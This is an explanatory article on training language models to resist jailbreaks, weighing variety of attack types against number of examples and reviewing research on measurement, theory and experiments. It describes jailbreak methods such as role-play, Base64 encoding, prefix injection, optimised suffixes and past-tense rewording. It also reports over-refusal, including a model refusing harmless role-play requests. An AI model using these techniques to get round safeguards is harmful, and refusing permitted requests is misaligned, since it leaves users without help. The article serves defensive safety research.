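# Diversity of attack types versus number of attack examples in training language models to resist jailbreaks

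## What counts as an attack type and what counts as another example

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon or a letter meant to defraud someone. A jailbreak is a prompt that obtains the forbidden answer anyway, usually by disguising the request. Developers collect jailbreaks and train their models to resist them, but nobody can collect them all, and new ones keep appearing. So a developer has to choose between collecting more kinds of disguise and collecting more examples of the kinds already known. Researchers who have studied this choice disagree, partly because some teams count as separate attack types what others count as variants of one type.

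### How a jailbreak works and how developers defend against it

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe a jailbreak as a short chain of steps. The attacker starts from a harmful request, which is the thing wanted, stated plainly. A transformation T turns the request into a new prompt, the model M answers that prompt, and a judge (a person or a program) decides whether the answer fulfils the original request:

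prompt = T(request), answer = M(prompt), success if Judge(answer, request) = true.

The judge compares the answer with the plain request and is not shown the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have made the original wording unrecognizable.

An attack type is a method of disguising or framing a harmful request. Examples include role-play, putting the request into a cipher, and appending an optimised suffix, which is a string of characters that a search algorithm has found to make refusal less likely. An attack example is one concrete prompt, made by applying an attack type to a harmful request. A fixed template gives exactly one example per request, while a method that uses a second language model to rewrite the request can give hundreds.

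Safety training changes the model itself, and one common method is direct preference optimisation, which Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) use in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. When the prompts are attacks and the preferred answers are safe, this is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks paired with the desired responses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks. It describes repeatedly searching for inputs that break the model and training on them, but warns that this alone is no "silver bullet".

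*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) takes two explanations from earlier research for why ordinary refusal training leaves gaps. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the prompt, such as a request in an unusual encoding, is so unlike anything in the safety training that the refusal does not carry over. Mismatched generalisation is the main reason to suspect that variety in training might help.

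A safety filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses input filters, which score each prompt and block it when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal needs to be measured alongside resistance because a system that refuses everything resists every attack. For their strongest filter, Peng and colleagues therefore set the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before retraining.

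### Attack success rate

The usual yardstick for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer as decided by a stated judge. That leaves open what one attempt is. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) divides the number of effective prompts by the number of all prompts. In much of the jailbreak literature the unit is instead the harmful request, so that, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the figure gives the share of the attacker's goals that some attack met. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this version as

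ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where n is the number of requests and sᵢ is 1 if at least one of the K responses allowed for request i passes the judge, and 0 otherwise.

The choice of unit can change the measured attack success rate much more than the training data does. If a model always resists nine attack types and always fails against a tenth, a tester who tries all ten on every request will measure an attack success rate of 10% per prompt and 100% per request.

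The number of tries matters just as much. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries raise the chance to about 60%, although the attack has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues found a flawed published comparison that gave one attack far more tries than the other. The first could draw on 392 responses per request (success rate 0.89), while the second got a single response (0.31). They also obtained a rate of 0.83 from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, without disguising the requests, by sending each one 50 times at a setting that makes the output highly random.

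The choice of judge can change the measured success rate further. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% under a keyword check and 2.7% under a language-model judge. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against one trained model and 20% against another, readers can therefore infer little about the models' training sets unless the unit, the number of tries and the judge match.

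### Three quantities and a budget of 2,000

Three quantities matter in a training set of attacks: the number of attack types, the number of examples of each type, and the number of distinct harmful requests that the attacks disguise. Studies often change two or all three together. The table shows three ways a developer could build a training set of 2,000 examples, and a smaller set for comparison.

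| Attack types | Examples of each type | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |

Comparing the sets of 2,000 examples with one another shows the effect of adding attack types while the total stays fixed, which is what matters to someone with a fixed budget. Sets with more types have fewer examples of each, so the comparison measures the gain from variety minus any loss from that reduction.

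To isolate the effect of quantity, an experimenter holds the attack types fixed and changes only the number of examples of each, such as by comparing 10 types with 20 examples each against the same 10 types with 200 each. Comparing 10 types with 20 examples each against 100 types with 20 each keeps the number of examples per type constant but raises the total from 200 to 2,000, so an improvement could come from the extra types or from the extra data.

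Differences in the underlying requests can also confound the comparison. If each attack type is a fixed template, 2,000 distinct examples of one type require 2,000 different requests, whereas 100 types can produce 2,000 examples from only 20 requests. If the single-type set then gives better results, the reason may be its wider range of subjects. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same 2,000 requests once each in every set and varying only the templates. Results for a single type also depend heavily on which type the experimenter picked, so one run with one type is weak evidence. Finally, a model that goes once through 200 examples gets a tenth of the training it would get from 2,000, so comparing the two set sizes varies the amount of training as well as the data.

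Egida, a dataset built by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, shows how far the number of prompts can exceed the number of requests and attack styles. It holds 61,830 prompts, made from 2,949 harmful requests and 20 attack styles. Each request appears about 21 times, in its plain wording and in each style. Every possible combination would make 61,929 prompts, but the team filtered out refusals by the model that wrote two of the styles.

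### Levels of description

The number of attack types in a dataset depends on how finely one describes them. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might have instructions not to reveal how detective novels end. One customer asks it to play the author's editor, checking the last chapter. A second asks it to play the detective dictating her memoirs, and a third asks it to play an actor rehearsing the final scene. A fourth asks for a short story in which two readers discuss the ending. Each wording works for any novel, so 20 novels give 80 prompts.

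These 80 prompts are four attack types with 20 examples each if we count by template. If we count by technique, they are two types, role-play with 60 examples and fictional framing with 20. Giarrusso and colleagues place both techniques in a single broad family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, so at that level there is one type with 80 examples.

Published schemes differ in the same way. Giarrusso and colleagues use three levels, with seven families at the top grouped by how a prompt gets past the safeguards. Xu and colleagues also have seven classes, but they are not the same seven. One holds prompts that another language model writes, another holds attacks guided by a model's output probabilities, and neither matches a family in the first scheme. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of safety filters, has three categories and 13 techniques, and leaves out attacks that a program generates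 separately for each target. Persuasion is also counted differently. Giarrusso and colleagues report an earlier catalogue of forty persuasion techniques in thirteen strategies, condense it to six, and put all six in one family. Nguyen and colleagues use five persuasion techniques and count them as one attack.

How attack types are counted matters because the standard test of generalisation uses a held-out attack type, one kept out of training and used only for testing. Egida's 20 styles come from nine named methods. One of these, ReNeLLM, hides a request inside some other task and appears in both the training and test sets. Its LaTeX and Python versions are used for training, and its "Teacher" version is used for testing. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count these as separate styles. Peng and colleagues split ReNeLLM similarly, with LaTeX tables and Python scripts for training and paragraph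 completion for testing, but they describe the test as an unseen variant of a known strategy. Their description is more careful, because resisting a new template of a familiar method is a smaller achievement than resisting a method entirely absent from training.

Even a well-chosen held-out type is a fixed test, whereas an adaptive attack is developed against the particular defence being tested. An adaptive attack may belong to a familiar type or to none.

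### Measuring diversity

Because the number of attack types depends so much on how types are defined, researchers also measure variety directly. Their methods differ, but all are meant to estimate coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible attacks a set represents.

The diversity measures that need the least computation compare wording. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against the others in its set and averages the results, so a low value means little repetition. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports 1 − Self-BLEU for single words, while *Be a Multitude to Itself* averages over sequences of one to five words. Sets of different sizes are hard to compare because a larger set offers more chances of overlap. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*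 (2023) therefore draws 100 random subsets of one fixed size from each set and averages their scores.

Other measures compare meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two prompts with vectors u and v is commonly 1 − cos(u, v), which is zero when the vectors point the same way. These measures use the average distance over all pairs of prompts as the diversity of the set.

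In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks can differ in their embeddings without differing in style, and they also consider word counts too crude to measure variety in style. The bookshop example supports this, because replacing one novel with another changes the words and the topic, which raises both scores even though the trick is the same. They instead use a grid that pairs 14 categories of harm with a list of attack styles, and train a program to fill as many cells as it can with working attacks.

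Counting tactic clusters also measures diversity, but it doesn't need a list of types drawn up in advance. A program or an annotator groups the prompts that share a tactic, and the number of groups is the measure. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) cites as an example WildTeaming, an earlier project that clustered jailbreaks written by real users. The count still depends on the level of grouping, because a looser rule yields fewer clusters. Xu and colleagues use "diversity" for something closer to a count of examples than of types. They rate an attack's diversity by how many variants it produces for a single goal, with fewer than ten as low and more than 100 as high.

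Attacks can also be compared by the activations they produce inside the model. Each layer computes a vector of activations for a prompt, and two prompts are close if their vectors are close. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded their activations at layer 15 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Prompts from different attack families overlapped heavily on a two-dimensional plot. If two attack types produce similar activations, training on both may add little, and the paper uses distances between activations to choose training examples. But the plot alone is weak evidence that attack types are redundant. Even 25 dimensions kept only 73% of the variance, so families that overlap in two dimensions may well separate in others.

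*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to test sets by requiring that a reworded prompt with the same concepts not raise the coverage score. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies it to training data by counting how many of a target list of internal safety features a dataset activates. Text written to activate those features covered 99.74% of the list, while the same budget of randomly generated safety text missed a substantial part of it. These scores are specific to one model. Another model may represent the same prompts differently, so a set that is diverse for one may be repetitive for the other.

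### Four hypotheses

There are four hypotheses about how a developer should allocate the 2,000 examples. More than one could be true, since a model could gain from new attack types up to some number and from extra examples after that, but they imply different ways to spend additional money.

Some researchers hold that the variety of attacks matters more than the number of examples. Wang and colleagues call a wide breadth of known failures essential to robustness. The reasoning is that a model trained on many types of attack is more likely to have seen something like the next one. If this is right, training on 100 types with 20 examples each should work better than training on one type with 2,000 examples when the test uses held-out attack types.

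Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the volume of data affects robustness more than its variety does, and that a mix of attack styles and topics "helps with robustness but is not fundamental". If so, going from 20 to 200 examples of the same 10 types should lower the attack success rate more than spreading a fixed 2,000 examples over more types.

The training method may also matter more than either the diversity of attack types or the number of examples. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two methods, ACT and BCT. On the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, fixed attack templates succeeded 63.2% of the time before training with either method, 51.0% after BCT and 2.4% after ACT. A gap that large would be hard to produce by changing the mix of examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the attack success rate was 0.0% after BCT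 and 4.5% after ACT, with overlapping margins of error, so ACT's advantage depends on the model. The test also held out harmful behaviours, and resisting attacks that use new requests does not establish resistance to new attack types.

Peng and colleagues doubt that developers can ever cover enough attacks in advance, because attackers have broken one defence after another, some within hours of release. They propose responding quickly to new jailbreaks instead. The developer watches for them, takes one or a few examples of each, has a language model write about 1,000 more attempts in the same style, and retrains the input filter on these. New attack types therefore come from attackers, and the developer generates more examples of each. This approach assumes that somebody can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, and it doesn't prevent harm from the first one.

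## Theory and earlier results on variety and quantity

Whether variety should help depends on why refusal training fails on new attacks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the two usual explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which suggest different remedies.

### Why refusals fail to carry over

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining data is far larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model learns abilities that no refusal example covers. One example is reading Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Large models learn to read it in pretraining, but their safety training probably contains no Base64 requests to refuse. Wei and colleagues tried 32 harmful requests on the leading models of early 2023. GPT-4 answered 3% of them in plain English and 34% when both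 the request and the answer were in Base64. The gap was smaller for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 3% in Base64, mostly because it couldn't understand the prompt.

An attack called prefix injection exploits competing objectives in what training rewards. The prompt tells the model to begin its reply with words such as "Absolutely! Here's". Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer. The attack worked on 22% of the requests against GPT-4, compared with 6% when the opening was "Hello!"

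Wei and colleagues attribute competing objectives to the training objective rather than the dataset. If they are right, training on new attack types would not remove the conflict, though it might teach the model to resolve it safely more often. They also do not expect more data or larger models to fix mismatched generalisation, because refusals are not guaranteed to generalise as far as a model's abilities do.

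Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, offers a rough test of training against one attack type, because Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked on 75% of the requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude, which refused even a harmless request in the same framing. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against Claude. This fits the idea that training against one attack type does not protect against the others, but the researchers had no access to Anthropic's training data and call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a "prominent hypothesis".

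The strongest attacks in the study were combinations. One combined prefix injection, Base64, a ban on common refusal phrases and several constraints on style and format, and it worked on 94% of the requests against GPT-4. Ten basic techniques can form 1,023 combinations, so a developer who counts each combination as an attack type cannot realistically collect them all. Training on varied attacks would have to teach the model resistance that carries over from individual techniques to their combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that resistance may not carry over in this way, and that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together.

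### What refusal training changes inside a model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied these failures in small models whose training data they controlled completely. They invented an artificial language in which every input combines a task with some text. Whether an input counts as unsafe depends on the pairing, much as "design" and "bomb" are each acceptable in some sentences but not together. Safety training taught the models to give an empty reply to unsafe inputs. To imitate mismatched generalisation, they used task words that had the same function as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety training.

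The team then compared activations. If a(x) is the average activation for input x at some layer, and μ_safe and μ_unsafe are the averages over plainly safe and plainly unsafe inputs, the measure is

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖.

A positive value means that the input lies closer to the safe average. Safety training separated safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Successful jailbreaks moved towards the safe cluster, and stronger attacks moved further. Jain and colleagues also isolated the change that safety training made to the model's weights, and found that it acted strongly on plainly unsafe inputs but hardly at all on safe inputs or jailbreaks. The model did not refuse a disguised request because it processed the request as if it were harmless.

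The comparison included only successful attacks, so it describes the model's activations during working jailbreaks but can't show how often similar activations lead to a harmful answer. It also used the artificial language, though the team found the same two clusters for safe and unsafe English instructions in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models.

If each disguise moves prompts into the safe cluster in a different way, extra examples of one disguise may protect only against that disguise, which would favour variety. However, when the team multiplied the weight change from safety training by a factor greater than one, the model with the weakest safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe inputs. Part of its weakness therefore came from how little the training had changed its weights, and could be reduced without adding attack types or examples.

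### Average-case and worst-case training

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which researchers first used for image classifiers. For an input x with correct label y, a model with parameters θ and a set S of changes open to the attacker, the aim is

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum represents the attacker looking for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum represents the developer adjusting the model to do well despite that change.

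Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, give a version for language models:

minimise over θ: α · E[−log p(safe answer | request + attack)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(normal answer | normal prompt)].

The first term falls as the safe answer to an attack becomes more probable. The second preserves the model's usefulness on ordinary prompts. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

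Both formulas leave open what to do when attacks come in several types. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out two possibilities. If R(Sᵢ) is the error rate under attacks of type i, then for n types

R_avg = (R(S₁) + … + R(Sₙ)) / n,
R_max = the error rate when the attacker picks the most damaging type for each input.

The average success rate across attack types can rank models differently from the success rate of an attacker who chooses the best type for each request. Suppose nine types of attack each succeed against model A on 2% of requests, and a tenth succeeds on 92%, while each of the ten succeeds against model B on 15%. A has the lower average success rate, 11% against 15%. But an attacker who can choose the type for each request succeeds against A on at least 92% of requests. If B fails on the same requests under every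 type, that attacker succeeds against B on only 15%.

To minimise the average loss across attack types, the developer trains on an attack of every type for every input. To minimise the worst-case loss, the developer generates the same attacks but trains only on the one with the highest loss for each input. Worst-case training doesn't fix the number of examples per type in advance, because types that the model already resists drop out and the rest take up more of the training. With either method, the compute needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

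### What image classifiers showed

An attack on an image classifier changes a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers asked about quantity and variety in this setting before they asked about them for jailbreaks.

On quantity, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that resisting attacks can take many more training samples than ordinary accuracy does. Their simplest model has two classes of points in d dimensions, scattered around opposite centres. They set the scatter so that a single sample is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker may then shift every coordinate by up to ε, the number of samples n needed for the same accuracy satisfies

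c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants and ε is neither very small nor very large. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, whatever the learning algorithm. With few samples, all that the learner knows about the centres amounts to a slight lean in each coordinate, and an attacker who can shift every coordinate at once can cancel it.

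Experiments showed a similar gap. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 87% of ordinary test images but only 47% of attacked ones. Its score on attacked training images was roughly 50 points higher than on attacked test images. On a larger set of house-number photographs, accuracy on ordinary images levelled off with far fewer training samples than accuracy on attacked ones.

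Robustness doesn't always require more data. Schmidt and colleagues showed that when every feature is either +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes the attack, and a single sample is again enough. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that unlabeled samples can supply much of the additional data needed. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that extra data can at first widen the difference in error between robust and ordinary models.

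"More data" in this work means more pictures. Adversarial training generates a new attack on each picture every time the model trains on it, so the developer never runs short of attack examples. The closest counterpart for a language model is the number of distinct harmful requests. The theorems don't cover the effect of making 200 prompts from each request instead of 20, and they apply to only one kind of change at a time.

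Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 classes of photographs and tested each network against 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven strengths each. One type, elastic deformation, bends the picture slightly. Training on its stronger versions generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against all four other types. Two of the other types were L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value, and L2 attacks, which limit the combined size of all the changes. Networks trained on L2 attacks did slightly worse against L∞ attacks than networks trained on L∞ attacks, but better against every other type. Later that year, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent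 from training.

Tramèr and Boneh tried to remedy this by training on several attack types at once. The table shows their results on CIFAR10 for L∞ and L1 attacks. An L1 attack limits the sum of all changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot.

| Training attacks | Accuracy when the attacker picks the worse type | Average accuracy over the two types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
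| L1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, average-case training | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, worst-case training | 61.1% | 64.1% |

Like training on a single attack type, worst-case training uses one attacked version of each picture, so its advantage can't come from more attack examples per picture. But it picked the harder of two attacks each time, which may account for some of the gain. Adding the second type raised accuracy by 8 points over L1 training alone and by 45 points over L∞ training alone, so the benefit depended heavily on which type was already in use. Average-case and worst-case training differed by less than 2 points in accuracy.

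Covering both types still lowered accuracy. A network that matched the best specialist against each type could have reached 66.2% accuracy against the worse attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts can be unavoidable. In their model, an input has one strong feature that usually equals the correct label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. L∞ noise can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one, while an L1 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on reversing the strong feature but is too small to reverse all the weak ones. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and no classifier can get an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

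They also tested attacks that blend two types. A CIFAR10 network trained on both L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts labelled 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker forms of the two. Training on each type separately left the network more vulnerable to mixed attacks, as also happens when attackers combine jailbreaks.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

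A developer who collects attacks from real users can estimate how much variety is still missing. The method, Good–Turing estimation, comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good. Suppose that each attack is an independent draw that belongs to type i with probability pᵢ. After n attacks, type i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen type is therefore

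E[U] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

The probability that type i has turned up exactly once is n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because the single appearance could be at any of n positions. If N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

E[N₁] / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

This is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n. For 1,000 attacks the two sums differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, so N₁/n is a good estimate of the chance that the next attack is of a new type. The reasoning also works without algebra. If the developer removes one attack from the collection at random, its type is missing from the remainder only if that attack was its sole example.

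If a collection of 1,000 attacks includes 60 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a type missing from the collection is 60/1,000, or 6%. The estimate is the same whether the other 940 attacks belong to five types or 300.

The level of description matters. If 50 of the 60 are new templates for techniques already in the collection, and each of the other ten is the only example of its technique, the chance of an unseen technique is 1%. A new type is also not always dangerous, since the model may refuse it anyway.

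The formula assumes that attacks are drawn independently from a fixed pool, but a deliberate attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. Once a developer has trained on every type in the collection, attackers have a reason to avoid those types, and the chance that a determined attacker uses an unseen type could be close to 100% while the estimate stays at 6%. Copying also distorts the estimate. If another user had reposted each of the 60 singletons once, no type would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, even though the collection contained no new types. The estimate is most useful for predicting attacks from users who keep drawing on the same pool of known tricks.

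### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attack

Attacks of one type can also differ in strength. A longer optimised suffix makes a stronger attack because the search algorithm can adjust more tokens, but finding it takes more memory and computing time. Fu and colleagues asked whether training on short suffixes could protect a model against long ones.

Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a single-layer transformer without the usual non-linear steps. It reads N worked examples of a linear rule, then M further examples that an attacker has altered within a fixed distance, and predicts the answer to a final question. If the model trains with M_train altered examples and faces M_test, its expected error is at most

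O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴),

where d is the number of dimensions of each example and O(·) hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the two lengths, and it stays the same as long as √M_test / M_train does. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the N clean examples, and that the model trains on a simplified loss that is never lower than the true one. Because the bound is a ceiling with unknown constants, it can't tell a developer how many tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough.

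The experiments used five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained each with suffixes of one of six lengths between 5 and 50 tokens, all found by GCG, a widely used search algorithm. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

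When GCG also supplied the test attacks, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This is stronger evidence for the practical claim than for the square root, because almost any formula that rises with test length and falls with training length would correlate with the results. The significance tests also treat the 48 points per model as independent, although they come from only six trained versions of each model.

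So weaker examples can protect against stronger attacks of the same type, an effect that the number of prompts doesn't capture. Strong examples still help, since longer training suffixes generally led to lower attack success rates. With images, Schmidt and colleagues got their best results at almost every attack strength by training on the strongest attacks.

The benefit was less consistent against attacks other than GCG. Against two other suffix-search methods, some models showed no relationship with suffix length, and Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several attacks. They also tested PAIR, in which another language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary prose. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Training on suffixes therefore gave some protection against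 a different type of attack, but training on longer, stronger suffixes didn't increase it.

### What remains open for language

The image results all start from a precisely defined set S, such as every change of at most a given size to each pixel. No one can define the set of all ways to disguise a request, so the maximum in the training objective covers only the disguises that the developer can generate. A model that does well on the hardest known attack type may still fail on a new one.

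A small change to a picture also doesn't change its correct label, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But rewording a request can change its meaning, and a role-play prompt may be entirely innocent. Adding attack types can therefore teach a model to refuse a style regardless of content, as seems to have happened with Claude v1.3 and role-play. The image theorems don't account for this problem.

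It is also unclear whether attack types in language conflict as L1 and L∞ attacks do. The impossibility proof works because each attack destroys the feature that the classifier needs against the other. A language model might avoid this conflict by working out what the user wants and judging that, which would help against both Base64 and role-play. If training on a moderate number of types produces this ability, the developer could use the rest of the budget for more examples, but if the model learns a separate defence for each type, every new type would need its own examples.

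The results on quantity don't settle how many examples that would take. Schmidt and colleagues' bounds apply to a learner that starts from nothing, whereas a language model begins safety training with a broad grasp of what requests mean and may need only a few examples of each way of disguising them. None of the theorems gives the number of extra examples of an old attack type that would help as much as one new type, so they can't show whether 100 types with 20 examples each would beat 10 types with 200 each.

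## Experiments that vary attack types and example counts

The most direct way to compare variety with quantity is to train copies of one model on different sets of attacks and then attack every copy the same way. Researchers have done this with sets ranging from 50 attacks to tens of thousands of prompts. They reached different conclusions, largely because adding attack types or examples usually changed something else.

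### Repairing a single gap

One of the simplest ways to disguise a harmful request is to put it in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, asked models how people used to do something harmful instead of how to do it. On GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, the plain wording worked for 1 of 100 harmful requests. A single past-tense rewording worked for 57, and at least one of 20 rewordings worked for 88.

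They then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. All four training runs used the same 394 attack examples and varied only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in.

| Share of attack examples in the mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success rate | Over-refusal |
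|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

About eight rewordings of each request were enough to teach the model to refuse past-tense versions of requests it had not trained on. But the attack's success rate after training ranged from 0% to 24% with the same attack examples, so neither their number nor their variety can explain the difference. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data kept the model usable but made it less resistant to the attack. Among the mixes that stopped every attack, the one with the most ordinary conversations still raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects from 3% to 22%.

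Andriushchenko and Flammarion never tried fewer than 394 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have worked. They also tested the retrained model only on past-tense attacks, so it's unclear whether the training helped against any other type. The harmless test requests covered the same subjects as the harmful ones but weren't in the past tense, so the model may refuse innocent questions about history more often than the table suggests.

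### More examples or more styles

Past-tense rewording is also one of the training styles in Egida, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used to conclude that volume matters more than variety. Their experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Meta and Alibaba had already given all four models safety training, so the results describe the effect of additional safety training.

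The team grouped the harmful requests into nine broad topics and trained models on six. The test used the other three (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and nine attack styles absent from training, so a model couldn't do well simply by recognising a request or a template from training.

The team ran the training prompts on each model and kept those that produced a harmful answer. They used that answer as the rejected one in direct preference optimisation. The preferred answer came from one of two other models, which received the plain request with an instruction to reply safely. Each model therefore had its own training set of between 2,153 and 6,410 examples.

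More examples made all four models more resistant. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving at a roughly steady rate. Training on a full set lowered the attack success rate by 10% to 30% (apparently percentage points) and cost about $3 in computing for a small model and $20 for a large one. Model family also mattered, since after 1,000 examples the smaller Llama model was safer than the Qwen model nine times its size.

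Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles and, separately, on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics. The training split lists only 11 styles, so the twelfth is presumably the plain wording. Greater variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, "but not significantly", and the number of examples had a stronger effect. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark whose makers also trained a model to resist attacks.

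The strength of this evidence about variety depends on whether the total number of examples stayed fixed as the team added styles. The captions in the paper's Appendix E describe "an increasing number of samples, obtained from an increasing number of styles". The text does not specify whether the team trained on several set sizes for each number of styles, which would allow comparisons at equal totals, or added examples along with every style.

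Even at equal totals, a comparison with a single style would have to use small sets, because 2,153 to 6,410 examples spread over 12 styles average only about 180 to 530 each. A developer following this method would run out of examples of most single styles long before reaching 2,000. The main volume experiments drew on the whole training split, so they measured the gain from enlarging a collection that was already varied. They do not show that 2,000 examples of one style would work as well as 2,000 spread over a dozen.

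The number of weight updates probably also grew with the number of examples. The smaller models trained in batches of eight, so one pass through 200 examples made 25 updates and one pass through 2,000 made 250. Repeating the 200 examples ten times would have shown how much of the benefit came from new data rather than extra updates.

The test was also limited to nine attack styles with fixed templates, so no attacker adjusted a prompt after a refusal. Seven of the nine were variants from one tool, FuzzLLM, and an eighth came from ReNeLLM, which also supplied two of the training styles. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report the mean over attacks, so if each style counts equally, the FuzzLLM variants make up 78% of the average. Training on more styles could greatly improve resistance to the ninth style, a role-play prompt called DAN, but barely change the average.

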